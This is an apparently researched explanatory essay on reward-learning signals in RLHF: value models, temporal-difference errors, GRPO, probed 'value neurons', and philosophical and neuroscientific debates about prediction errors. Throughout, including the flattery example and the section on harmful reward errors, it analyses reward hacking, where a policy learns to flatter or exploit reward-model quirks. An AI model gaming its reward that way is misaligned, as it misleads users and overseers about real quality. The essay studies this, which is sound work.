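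The value model is trained to predict the reward model's score, so its correct prediction is the expected ground-truth reward plus the expected reward error. Every temporal-difference error is likewise the sum of a ground-truth part and a reward-error part. Suppose the reward model adds an undeserved 0.7 for flattery and the policy flatters the user in half of its answers. A perfect value model then includes 0.35 for flattery in its first prediction. Flattery contributes +0.35 to the temporal-difference error where the policy starts to flatter and −0.35 where it could have flattered but doesn't. Once the policy flatters in every answer, the first prediction includes the full 0.7, and the flattering phrase adds nothing to the temporal-difference error.

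Anyone who has the reward model and the policy can compute the correct predictions by sampling continuations, without asking annotators. The value model's errors therefore can't contain information about people's preferences that the reward model and policy lack, but they may make some of the information in those models easier to find. For example, a sharp fall in the value model's prediction after "I'm not entirely sure" would suggest a penalty for hedging, which researchers could then test with edited answers.

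Shan and colleagues describe value modelling as resistant to reward hacking, because using a value estimate as a baseline doesn't change the average objective. This limits the harm from the value model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against the reward model's mistakes, since the reward model's score is the objective.

### How accurate value models are

Researchers check a value model by having the policy finish the same partial answer many times and averaging the rewards. The detailed checks below use mathematics problems, where a program marks the final answer right or wrong, so the value of a partial answer is the policy's chance of finishing it correctly.

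Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, sampled 256 continuations from each step of answers by DeepSeekMath 7B. The share of the value model's predictions within 0.05 of the sampled average started low and rose to about 65 per cent during training. The predictions got worse towards the end of an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more than later ones do. When the policy wrote five possible next steps, the value model picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training.

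Yet explained variance, the standard measure of a value model's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which suggests a well-trained model. A value model can score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but assigning credit within an answer requires much finer distinctions between possible next steps on the same problem.

Some of the value model's errors arise because developers often initialize it as a copy of the reward model, which learned to score finished answers and tends to give partial ones low scores. Suppose every answer ends with a score of 1, so that the correct prediction is 1 throughout. If the copied model's predictions instead climb from 0.1 to 1 as the answer gets longer, nearly every token gets a positive error, and early tokens get larger advantages than late ones. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*,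 observed this pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its answers became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6 per cent of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

The proposed remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the value model on answers from a fixed policy. It then sets λ = 1 for the value model's training targets, so that the final score is not reduced at earlier positions. For the policy's advantages, it uses a λ slightly below 1. The success rate rose to 41.9 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for GRPO. With λ = 1 for the policy as well, the rate was only 29.4 per cent, so the policy learned better when its advantages also used the value model's later predictions.

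A bad value model can mislead the policy whenever λ is below 1, because the predictions it makes after a token stay in that token's advantage, as the formula with ε shows. Yuan and colleagues also argue that using any value function adds no bias to the policy's average update, but their derivation removes only the prediction made just before the token.

Long answers make the policy more dependent on the value model. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that at λ = 0.95, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The paper raises λ with the answer's length so that the weights add up to about 5 per cent of that length, which is 50 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 500 for one of 10,000. With λ fixed at 0.95, they would add up to 20 for both. Even with the higher λ, the last error has practically no weight at the first token, so the opening of a long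 answer still gets information about the final score almost entirely through the value model.

With this change and several others, a Qwen model of the same size averaged 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME. DAPO, a method without a value model, had reached 50. Leaving out the value model's initial training cut the result to 11 per cent, and going back to a fixed λ cut it to 45. Yue and colleagues also added a loss that imitates correct answers, and without it the result was 54, so the value model doesn't account for all of the lead over DAPO.

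Larger value models don't seem to be the solution. Shan and colleagues trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, ten times at each size. The errors were about the same at every size and varied sharply between repeats. The researchers suggest that the design is at fault, because an ordinary value model produces its number in a single pass, while judging whether a half-finished solution will work may take many steps of reasoning. The theory they cite proves this for some specially constructed problems, but not for ordinary mathematics questions. Their experiment supports the explanation more directly. When the value model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, its errors were lower at every size and fell as the model grew.

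The next table shows how often each kind of value model picked the best of several next steps.

| Number of possible steps | Guessing | Ordinary value model | Value model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary value model does better than guessing but is still usually wrong when there are four or more options. On problems like those in its training data, its mean squared error was 0.067, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26. A single temporal-difference error of +0.3 is hardly larger than that, so it could easily come from a bad prediction instead of a good step. (If neighbouring predictions miss in the same direction, some of the miss cancels.)

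### What GRPO gives up

GRPO avoids these problems by using no value model. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, based on how far the answer's score is above or below its group's average. That average estimates the expected score at the start of an answer, so it replaces only the value model's first prediction. The average needs no training and always reflects the current policy. GRPO also saves memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that the value model for a 7-billion-parameter policy takes up 112 GB during training.

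Suppose the group's average is 0.2 in the three-token example. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, all three tokens get +0.8, including the second, where the expected score fell. Using the group average preserves the sum of the temporal-difference errors but loses how they were spread over the answer. If a solution begins well and then goes wrong, GRPO gives the good opening the same negative advantage as the mistake.

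GRPO can still learn which steps matter, but it needs more answers to do so. If a step appears more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones, its advantages will be positive on average over many samples. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, identifies these steps more directly. The policy writes nine extra continuations from each step, and their average score replaces the value model's prediction. Each update took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the policy matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took.

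It is unclear how much the location helps in practice. Shan and colleagues compared methods on six mathematics benchmarks and got an average accuracy of 50.2 per cent with GRPO, 50.4 with VC-PPO and 51.9 with the value model that reasons first. This last method took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. The difference between GRPO and VC-PPO is far smaller than the six points that VC-PPO's developers reported, though the two teams used different models and data. In *LightningRL* (2026), adding a value model to a system that writes blocks of tokens at once lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 90.3 to 80.7 per cent. The researchers suspect that abrupt changes from block to block made the value model's predictions unreliable.

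There is less evidence from training on human preferences. In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a learned reward model's scores, once with PPO and once with GRPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the PPO policy had a win rate of 52.9 per cent and the GRPO policy 51.5. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, the GRPO policy was slightly ahead, at 36.3 against 35.6. PPO's value model made no clear difference, but the experiment didn't measure the value model's accuracy.

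### Value signals inside the language model

A language model may predict its own success even without a separate value model. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such predictions in individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers in a layer's internal state.

Xu and colleagues first trained a small network, called a probe, to read a layer's internal state and predict whether the answer would be correct, using temporal-difference errors as the training loss. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights in the probe. The probe made its predictions before the language model had written any of its answer, and they stayed about as good with less than 1 per cent of the inputs. Xu and colleagues call the remaining inputs "value neurons".

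They also looked for "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells whose firing tracks errors in predicting reward. They split answers into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success at each boundary by sampling continuations. The change from one boundary to the next is a temporal-difference error. They trained a second probe to predict these changes from the model's internal state, and again a small share of the inputs was enough. One neuron in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step in a solution and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

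In the causal tests, zeroing the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent over the four layers tested. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen by a probe for next-token prediction did no harm either, and the most damaging of the other selection methods left accuracy at 65.8 per cent. In another test, zeroing the value neurons in the second layer lowered accuracy by 38 and 40 points on two sets of mathematics problems and by 16 points on science questions, but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. Zeroing these neurons also worsened the predictions from dopamine neurons in later layers.

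Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing such neurons could disrupt the model whatever they encode. A different set of sampled answers might also lead to a different selection of neurons. In the comparison between reasoning and recall, neurons that the model needs for reasoning in general would produce the same pattern even if they had nothing to do with reward.

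The value neurons' predictions may partly reflect how hard a question looks. Across four models and two benchmarks, their average AUC for predicting a correct answer was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for one of the models it predicted correctness better than the value neurons did on both benchmarks.

The results don't support calling the dopamine neurons error signals. In PPO, the training program uses a temporal-difference error to correct the value model and update the policy. The dopamine neurons' activity correlates with changes in the chance of success, but the paper doesn't show that the language model uses it to correct a prediction. The probe was also trained and tested only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so the correlation applies only to large changes. The signal is still useful in practice. When the probe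 chose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, accuracy averaged 72.3 per cent over three models, compared with 66.1 per cent for a random choice.

All these experiments rewarded correct answers, so they provide no evidence about whether language models track what people prefer or what a reward model would score highly.

### Using the reward model's hidden states

A reward model's final layer reduces an answer's hidden state, which consists of thousands of numbers, to one score. Li and colleagues' method, GraphAE, uses the hidden states to adjust the scores within a group of answers. If two answers have similar hidden states but very different scores, GraphAE moves the scores closer together.

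Let rᵢ be an answer's original score, xᵢ its adjusted score, and kᵢⱼ the similarity of two answers' hidden states, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. GraphAE chooses the adjusted scores that minimise

Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ)² + β Σ kᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the second sum counts each pair once and β sets the strength of the smoothing. For a group of two answers, the average stays the same and the gap between the scores shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2βk. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, β = 1 and k = 0.5, the gap halves and the adjusted scores are 1.0 and 0.6. If the hidden states are so different that k is close to zero, the scores hardly change. GRPO then calculates its advantages from the adjusted scores.

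For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the win rate from 51.5 to 57.8 per cent on Arena-Hard and from 36.3 to 42.9 per cent on AlpacaEval with the length correction. The gain depended on using the right hidden states. Swapping them at random between answers made the policy worse than ordinary GRPO. Measuring similarity by the scores alone made little difference, and using the policy's own hidden states gave a smaller improvement.

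Li and colleagues also moved every score towards the group's average by the same proportion, to check whether any smoothing would help. This is a weak control, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same proportion, so the advantages should barely change. But it does indicate how much results vary between training runs. The AlpacaEval results ranged from 34.5 to 36.4 across four strengths of this smoothing, so GraphAE's improvement looks too large to be chance.

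The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about answer quality that is lost in the single score. But the judges were other language models and the experiment had no ground-truth reward, so it doesn't show directly that the adjusted scores have smaller reward errors. GraphAE should help most with errors that affect one answer and not its neighbours. If the reward model overrates flattery in general, and flattering answers have similar hidden states, they all get the same undeserved 0.7, and averaging their scores won't remove it.

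## Whether the error signals represent anything

Researchers can learn from a preference residual or a temporal-difference error, just as a passer-by can infer rain from wet pavement. If these errors also represent something, as a weather report does, they can be correct or incorrect. Philosophers have debated whether the reward prediction errors in animal brains, which closely resemble the value model's temporal-difference errors, represent anything.

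### Shea's argument

The argument starts from a discovery about midbrain neurons that release dopamine. These neurons fire at a low background rate and briefly fire faster when a monkey gets an unexpected squirt of juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the burst follows the light, and the juice has no effect. If the light comes on but no juice follows, firing drops below the background rate when the juice was due. The neurons seem to signal the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

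Shea works with a simplified system that chooses between actions. For each action it stores V, the average reward to expect. After acting, it receives a reward r, computes the error δ = r − V, and adds a fraction α of the error to V. If V is 0.5, r is 1 and α is 0.1, the error is +0.5 and V rises to 0.55.

The argument then has three premises:

1. V is a representation. Its content is that the action brings a certain reward on average.
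2. A signal is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation.
3. The error has such a condition. An error of +0.5 is correct only if the reward exceeded V by 0.5.

It follows that the error is a metarepresentation. The second premise, Shea's criterion, is fairly strict, because it requires a metarepresentation to be about the content of another representation. The remark that a weather forecast was ten degrees too high meets this criterion, but the remark that the forecast is printed in blue ink does not.

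According to Shea, the error has both an indicative content, that V differs from the current feedback by a certain amount, and an imperative content, to revise V in proportion. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Her example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. Shea discusses a deflationary reading, on which the error's content doesn't involve V. For example, an error of +0.5 might mean only that this reward was better than usual. But if an action always brings a reward of 1 and the animal expects 0.5, the error is +0.5 even though the reward was no better than usual, so the signal is false on the deflationary reading. On Shea's reading it is true, and its truth explains why raising V makes the next prediction more accurate. A critic could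 change the content to "better than expected", but the expectation is V, so the correctness condition would again include V's content.

Correlations alone can't settle whether an error signal represents anything. Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition* criticises theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with best. Their example is a brain state that represents a red moving object. The brain builds this state partly from an earlier one that represents motion, and the final state should correlate with the earlier state at least as well as with the object. The theories then imply that the final state represents the earlier state instead of the object it is supposed to represent.

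A theory that also considers how a signal is used can avoid this problem. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) describes a representation as a signal between a sender and a receiver that share a function. The function can come from natural selection, learning or explicit design. The receiver has to act on some fact it can't detect directly, and it does better by responding to the signal. The signal's content is the relation to that fact that explains this improvement. For a prediction error, the fact is how far the prediction missed.

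Pain and Mann use this account to defend and extend Shea's conclusion. They apply it to "predictive processing", the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. In such a brain, a complicated model of the world generates many predictions, and each error concerns a particular prediction, not the model behind it. They don't consider it settled that brains work this way.

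### Objections to the argument

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor accepts that prediction errors have content but argues that they are evaluations, not representations. A belief is supposed to match the world and sometimes fails, whereas an error signal is supposed to encode a mismatch. Its content is roughly "Discrepancy of this size in this direction."

One of Figdor's objections to Shea's account is that representations are normally true or false, but a prediction can be slightly or wildly wrong, in either direction. This objection seems to fail, because Shea's indicative content already includes the size of the difference. She also argues that the brain sends no error signal when a prediction is right, which would be odd for a representation of whether predictions are right. But dopamine neurons firing at their background rate could represent an error of zero. The objection is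 even weaker for a training program, which handles zero like any other number.

Her objection to the imperative content is stronger. A brain may ignore a small or unreliable error, and she finds it hard to understand an optional instruction. Even if this objection holds for brains, it doesn't apply to ordinary reward model training, where the program multiplies each residual by the learning rate and changes the weights accordingly.

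The evaluations Figdor describes can still be wrong. She calls a signal a pessimistic misevaluation if it encodes a larger difference between prediction and feedback than the actual one, and an optimistic misevaluation if it encodes a smaller one. Someone reaching for a cup might overcorrect in the first case and undercorrect in the second. Shea and Figdor disagree about what kind of content an error signal has, but both count it as correct when it matches the actual difference.

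A more radical objection is that content explains nothing, because the physical workings of a system account for everything it does. Shea acknowledges this problem for theories of content in a reply to the philosopher Frances Egan. The objection is especially tempting for a computer program, since a few lines of arithmetic account for every change to a reward model's weights. Elsewhere, Shea argues that content is useful because correct representation helps to explain why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. The arithmetic explains why a weight rose by 0.03, but to explain why the new weight predicts people's choices better, we also have to mention what the labels and predictions are about.

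### Whether dopamine identifies what was mispredicted

Even if Shea is right, a single error represents only the size and direction of the miss, not which feature of the event was unexpected. In reward model training, the feature differences between the two answers supply that missing information. Many neuroscientists assume a similar arrangement in the brain, with dopamine permitting learning and other areas controlling what is learned.

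In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons supply some of the missing detail. Their rats smelled an odour that indicated whether to go to a left or right well, where they received one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, flavours they liked equally. During a session, the researchers sometimes changed the number of drops, which produced ordinary reward errors. At other times they changed only the flavour, so the rats' prediction was wrong but the reward was worth the same.

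The researchers analysed 30 neurons from seven rats, identifying them as probable dopamine neurons by their electrical waveforms and their response to reward. On average, the neurons fired more after a change of flavour, whichever flavour was new. A single neuron's firing therefore showed that something unexpected had happened, but not what it was.

The pattern of activity across all 30 neurons did differ between flavours. A decoder trained on some of the trials could identify the flavour on the others, but only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only in early trials after the change. By the last ten trials of a block, its accuracy had fallen to chance. If the neurons had been responding to taste alone, the decoder should have kept working, so the pattern seems to reflect a mispredicted flavour.

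Stalnaker and colleagues found something similar in brain scans of 23 people who had learned which pictures predicted sweet or savoury food smells. After an unannounced switch, a decoder identified the unexpected smell from midbrain activity about 64 per cent of the time (chance was 50 per cent). On the trials that followed, the decoder performed at chance. The human evidence is weaker, partly because scans measure blood oxygen, not the firing of dopamine neurons. The difference between the decoder's errors after switches of smell and after changes in the amount of reward was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

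Whether the brain uses this pattern is an open question. The researchers combined neurons from different rats, so no single rat produced the full pattern. They also couldn't tell whether the neurons encoded the missing flavour or the new one, and they describe the evidence as correlational. In other experiments they discuss, artificially activating dopamine neurons made rats associate a cue with a particular reward. The stimulation presumably didn't reproduce a natural firing pattern, so the details of what the rats learned may have come from elsewhere in the brain.

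Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman have proposed a theory on which dopamine signals errors in sensory predictions as well as in reward predictions. A rival "vector" model keeps reward as the only thing predicted but divides the error among features. It treats the predicted reward as a sum of contributions wᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a feature of the situation and wᵢ its weight. Different dopamine neurons then carry different parts of the error:

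δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γfᵢ′ − fᵢ)

Here N is the number of features, fᵢ′ is the value of feature i at the next step, and γ is the discount factor. The parts add up to the ordinary temporal-difference error.

This model explains recordings from mice that ran through a virtual maze and earned a reward by turning towards the side where they had seen more towers. On the way, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to its angle of view and others to towers on one side. At the end, nearly all of them responded to the reward, which the model's formula divides equally among them. A neural network with 64 features, trained on the same maze, produced a similar mixture of responses. The neurons that responded to towers fired more when a tower appeared on the side that already had more. Such a tower makes a correct turn more likely, so these neurons were responding to more than the sight of a tower.

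In the basic version of the vector model, the dopamine from different neurons mixes before it reaches the connections that learn, so the receiving cells respond only to the total. An experimenter who records the neurons separately can find out which feature changed, but if a signal's content depends on how the receiving cells use it, the dopamine signal has no content about that feature. A variant of the model keeps the feature-specific errors separate all the way to the receiving cells, and in that variant they could count as representations.

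The vector model also has trouble with the rats' response to flavour. It predicts no total error when one flavour replaces another of equal value, yet the average firing of the neurons Stalnaker and colleagues recorded rose after such a swap. The theory that dopamine signals sensory errors can explain this rise more easily. Neither the rat nor the mouse recordings show that the receiving areas read out the separate parts of the error.

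### Applying the criterion to the three errors

Shea's argument is about brains, so applying it to RLHF is an extrapolation. For the preference residual, the first premise requires the predicted probability p to be a representation. Developers design the reward model so that p will match people's choices, and under Pain and Mann's account, explicit design can give something the function it needs to have content.

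The training program responds to the residual whether or not anyone looks at it, and the reward model improves as a result. This counts against the sceptical view that p has meaning only because people interpret it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, and a number in a computer might too. But the residual's role in training makes it more like a signal in a brain than a word on a page, although its function still comes from the developers' intentions.

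If the predicted probability p is a representation, the preference residual passes Shea's test. A residual of +0.31 is correct if the label exceeded p by 0.31, and that condition concerns the content of the prediction. The program also uses the residual to revise the scores used to compute the prediction, which gives the residual imperative content.

The temporal-difference error also passes, but for most of an answer its feedback is the value model's own next prediction. An error of +0.3 then represents the first prediction as 0.3 below the second. That can be true even when the second prediction is the mistaken one, and the correction then makes the first prediction worse.

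In PPO, this error also has two receivers, the value model and the policy. The value model's update raises a prediction, and the policy's update makes a token more probable. Only the first update corrects a representation of future reward. The error therefore has one indicative content and two imperative contents, one for each receiver. The imperative content for the policy has no counterpart in Shea's simplified system, where only V changes.

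The reward error fails the test. If an answer is worth 0.5 and the reward model scores it 1.2, the score misrepresents the answer's worth by 0.7. The 0.7 is the size of the misrepresentation and doesn't represent anything itself, just as the distance by which a map misplaces a town isn't a symbol on the map. No part of the training program computes the error or responds to it separately from the score.

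The reward error can still carry information. If it is usually high for flattering answers, someone who knew that an answer's error was high could infer that the answer was probably flattering. In an experiment with a stand-in for the ground-truth reward, researchers can calculate the error and record it, and the recorded number represents something to them. If they then used that number to correct the reward model, it would become an error signal like the other two.

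(The "dopamine" neurons that Xu and colleagues found in language models don't pass on present evidence, because nobody has shown that the model uses their activity to correct a prediction.)

### A mislabelled pair

The preference residual could be about the annotator's preference, the recorded label or the reward model's own prediction. A mistaken label helps separate these possibilities. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 0.69 chance of being picked, and the annotator prefers that answer but clicks on the second by accident. The recorded label is 0, so the residual is −0.69. With the right label it would have been +0.31, so the accident reverses the direction of the correction.

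The residual must concern a relation between the prediction and something else, which could be the recorded label or the preference behind it. It can't be about the label alone, because a label of 0 gives a residual of −0.69 when the prediction is 0.69 but −0.10 when the prediction is 0.10. It can't be about the prediction alone either, because a prediction of 0.69 can give a residual of −0.69 or +0.31, depending on the label.

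A residual of −0.69 is correct if it represents how the prediction relates to the label, since the prediction was 0.69 above the label, but badly wrong if it represents how the prediction relates to the preference, since the annotator preferred the first answer and the prediction should have been higher.

Shea's wording favours the label. On his account, the content of a reward prediction error is that a prediction differs from the current feedback, which in this case is the label. Figdor's standard gives the same result, since the encoded difference equals the actual difference between prediction and input. The residual itself would be incorrect if the annotator clicked correctly, the label was 1, and a bug made the program output −0.69 anyway. The weights would change in the same way as after the misclick, but developers would need to correct the subtraction rather than the label.

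Honest disagreement among annotators also supports this reading. In the 70/30 case, the best-fitting prediction leaves a residual of −0.7 for each annotator who picks B. The residual is accurate as a measure of how far the prediction was from that annotator's label, but it would be false as a claim that the prediction was wrong by 0.7, because 0.7 is the right prediction for this group. The imperative content also makes sense on this reading, as an instruction to make a small revision that other annotators' labels can cancel.

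On a theory that ties content to function, the residual might be about the preference rather than the label, since developers collect labels to learn about preferences. Pain and Mann similarly connect the content of an error in a rat's brain to the lever the rat has to press, as well as to the signals inside its head. This wider reading helps explain why a reward model trained on many misclicks predicts preferences badly. But we can explain this equally well by saying that the labels misrepresent the preferences, while the residuals correctly compare the predictions with the labels. This second explanation also places the fault in the labels, where developers would have to fix it.

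The preference residual most plausibly represents how far the prediction was from the recorded label. How much information it carries about the preference itself depends on how reliably labels follow preferences.

### Reward as the target and reward as evidence

How to interpret the reward error depends on what reward is supposed to be. On a constitutive reading, reward is what the learner is trying to get, so it can't be right or wrong about anything further. On an evidential reading, reward is a sign of something else that matters, and it can be misleading.

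In the conference talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) defends the evidential reading for people and animals. In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal that updates predictions and the quantity whose long-run total the learner maximises. He argues that in natural agents, different things play these two roles.

If reward is an innate signal set off by things like food and sex, it can easily update predictions, but it makes a poor target. Science and love would matter only as ways to produce the signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it ("wireheading"). If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as their children's well-being, it makes a better target. But people have to learn those goals, and that learning would need its own target.

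De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. He compares them to the retinal signals that the brain uses as evidence of distance. The brain is estimating how far away an object is, not the retinal signals themselves. Evidence about basic value can also come from other sources. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without having tasted anything. On this view, a rational agent wouldn't press the button, because that would only give it misleading evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

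On the constitutive reading, a reward model's score in RLHF cannot be wrong, because the score is the answer's value. A policy that learns to score well by exploiting the reward model's quirks has then succeeded, and "reward hacking" is the wrong name for what it does. Developers who worry about reward hacking must therefore regard the score as evidence of an answer's value. But PPO maximises the score, subject only to a KL penalty, and has no independent estimate of the answer's value that could lead it to discount a suspicious score.

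The score can be treated as evidence even if it is sometimes wrong. De Font-Reaulx points out that temporal-difference learning can converge on the right values if the signal is correct on average in each situation (under standard assumptions that include storing a separate value for each situation). It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when the learner's target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. If an answer worth 0.5 scored 1.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half, the value model would learn 0.5. But a trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so if that score is 1.2, repetition won't average out the extra 0.7.

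De Font-Reaulx argues that the evidential reading does not require a real, objective value for the evidence to be about. He imagines Kurt, who is motivated to maximise holiness. Kurt's estimates of holiness can explain what he does even if nothing in the world is holy. Basic value is whatever plays the role in an agent's mind that holiness plays in Kurt's.

In ordinary RLHF, the ground-truth reward plays no such role in the policy's training, because no component estimates it separately from the score. De Font-Reaulx likens his proposal to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to treat human feedback as evidence about that reward, and to look for more evidence when the feedback might be misleading.

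## Which reward errors change the policy

A reward error of 0.7 can ruin a policy, make no difference or even help, depending on where it occurs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on how fast the ground-truth reward rises during training. That effect depends on how likely the policy is to give the affected answer and on the scores of its other answers.

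### How an answer gains probability

In the paper's simplified model, every possible answer has a number called a logit. The policy's probability for an answer is e raised to that logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, RLOO and GRPO, move the logits in the direction that raises the average score fastest. If the answers are independent, meaning that training on one doesn't directly move the logits of the others, then

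rate of change of y's logit = π(y) · A(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, and A(y) is its advantage, in this case its score minus the policy's current average score. The two are multiplied because a small rise h in y's logit moves a share hπ(y) of the probability from the policy's answers in general to y. The average score then changes by that share times the gap between y's score and the average.

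Suppose the policy's average score is 0, and the reward model overrates three answers by 0.7 each. (The table ignores the small effect of each error on the average.)

| True reward | Score | Probability | Rate with the true reward | Rate with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.3 | 15% | −0.15 | −0.045 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 15% | −0.015 | +0.09 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.001% | −0.000001 | +0.000006 |

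The first answer's logit falls with or without the error, but the error slows the fall. The second answer's logit should fall, but the error makes it rise. The error on the third answer also moves its logit in the wrong direction, but the effect is 15,000 times smaller because the policy hardly ever gives that answer.

### Benign, beneficial and harmful errors

Shang and colleagues describe five kinds of error.

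| Effect | Condition | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The wrong score is below the policy's starting average, and the answer isn't the best one | The answer doesn't gain probability |
| Benign | The policy almost never gives the answer at the start | The error has almost no influence |
| Beneficial | A mediocre answer, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | The policy reaches the best answer sooner |
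| Harmful | A bad answer outscores the best one | Reward hacking |
| Harmful | A bad answer, likelier than the best one, scores above the starting average but below the best | The policy stalls on the bad answer |

The first kind of error is benign because the average score never falls in this model. An answer that starts below the average stays below it, so its advantage is always negative. The best answer is an exception, because scoring it too low moves the policy away from the answer it should learn.

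For the second kind, Shang and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, training on the wrong scores produces nearly the same policy as training on the true ones. The proof covers only answers whose starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks quickly as training gets longer. In the simplest case, each extra unit of training time divides the threshold by about 22,000. The result therefore gives little assurance about long training runs, in which a rare answer may have time to become common.

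### Why training stalls on a mediocre answer

The paper's main example has five answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. At the start, the policy gives the best answer 5 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 50 per cent and each bad one 15 per cent, so its average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.

With a perfect reward model, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. Because probabilities sum to one, the best answer becomes less likely at first, even though its logit is rising. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the mediocre answer's advantage is close to zero and the best answer's is only about 0.2. By the time the best answer's probability has dropped below 1 per cent, its logit is still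 rising, but less than a twentieth as fast as at the start.

Now suppose the reward model gives the mediocre answer −1, a reward error of −1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score starts at −0.9, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.9. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.095 while every other logit falls, and the policy moves directly to the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. If p is the best answer's starting probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/p^(14/13) with the true rewards, and no faster than 1/p with the error. Dividing p by a thousand therefore increases the ratio between these two bounds by a factor of only 1.7. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the proof also applies only when p is below about one in a million. But simulations showed the same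 attraction to the mediocre answer at starting probabilities of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, which the proof doesn't cover.

The same numbers illustrate the second kind of harmful error. Suppose the answer that scores 0.8 has a ground-truth reward of −1. The reward model still ranks the best answer first, so a policy trained for long enough would learn to give it. Until then, the policy gives the −1 answer nearly every time. Shang and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking, but a developer who stopped training during the stall would see the usual symptoms of a higher score and a lower ground-truth reward.

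Real answers aren't independent. A half-finished proof has much in common with a complete one, so training that makes the first more likely may also make the second more likely. In the general form of the rule, every other answer z adds a term equal to π(z) · A(z) times the similarity between its features and those of the answer in question. If the mediocre and best answers have similar features, the mediocre one needn't stall the policy, and giving it a low score may even prevent the policy from reaching the best answer. If their features point in opposite directions, the stall gets worse and may be permanent.

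The theory also doesn't cover deep networks. It describes a linear softmax policy, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, trained on a single prompt with no KL penalty. It assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a few sampled answers. The simulations produced similar stalls with sampled gradients, but only in a very small case.

### Credit for partly correct answers

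Partial credit is a common way to give a mediocre answer an intermediate score. Shang and colleagues tested it by adding two instructions to each prompt, such as to begin the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise, which they also treated as the true reward.

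Suppose the policy follows only the easy instruction in 58 per cent of its answers, both instructions in 2 per cent and neither in 40 per cent, and treat each group as a single answer. If following one instruction earns partial credit of 0.5, the average score is 0.31. The logit for following only the easy instruction then rises at a rate of 0.58 × 0.19 = 0.11, and the logit for following both rises at 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014. With all-or-nothing credit, the first logit falls and the second rises at about 0.02.

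The experiments roughly matched this prediction. When one instruction started out much easier than the other, a policy trained with partial credit could end up learning only the easy one, while a policy trained with all-or-nothing credit could learn both. But all-or-nothing credit succeeded in only about half of these runs. In the rest, the policy learned neither instruction, because it has to produce some fully correct answers by chance before it can learn from them. With other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both under partial credit even though one started out much easier. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work.

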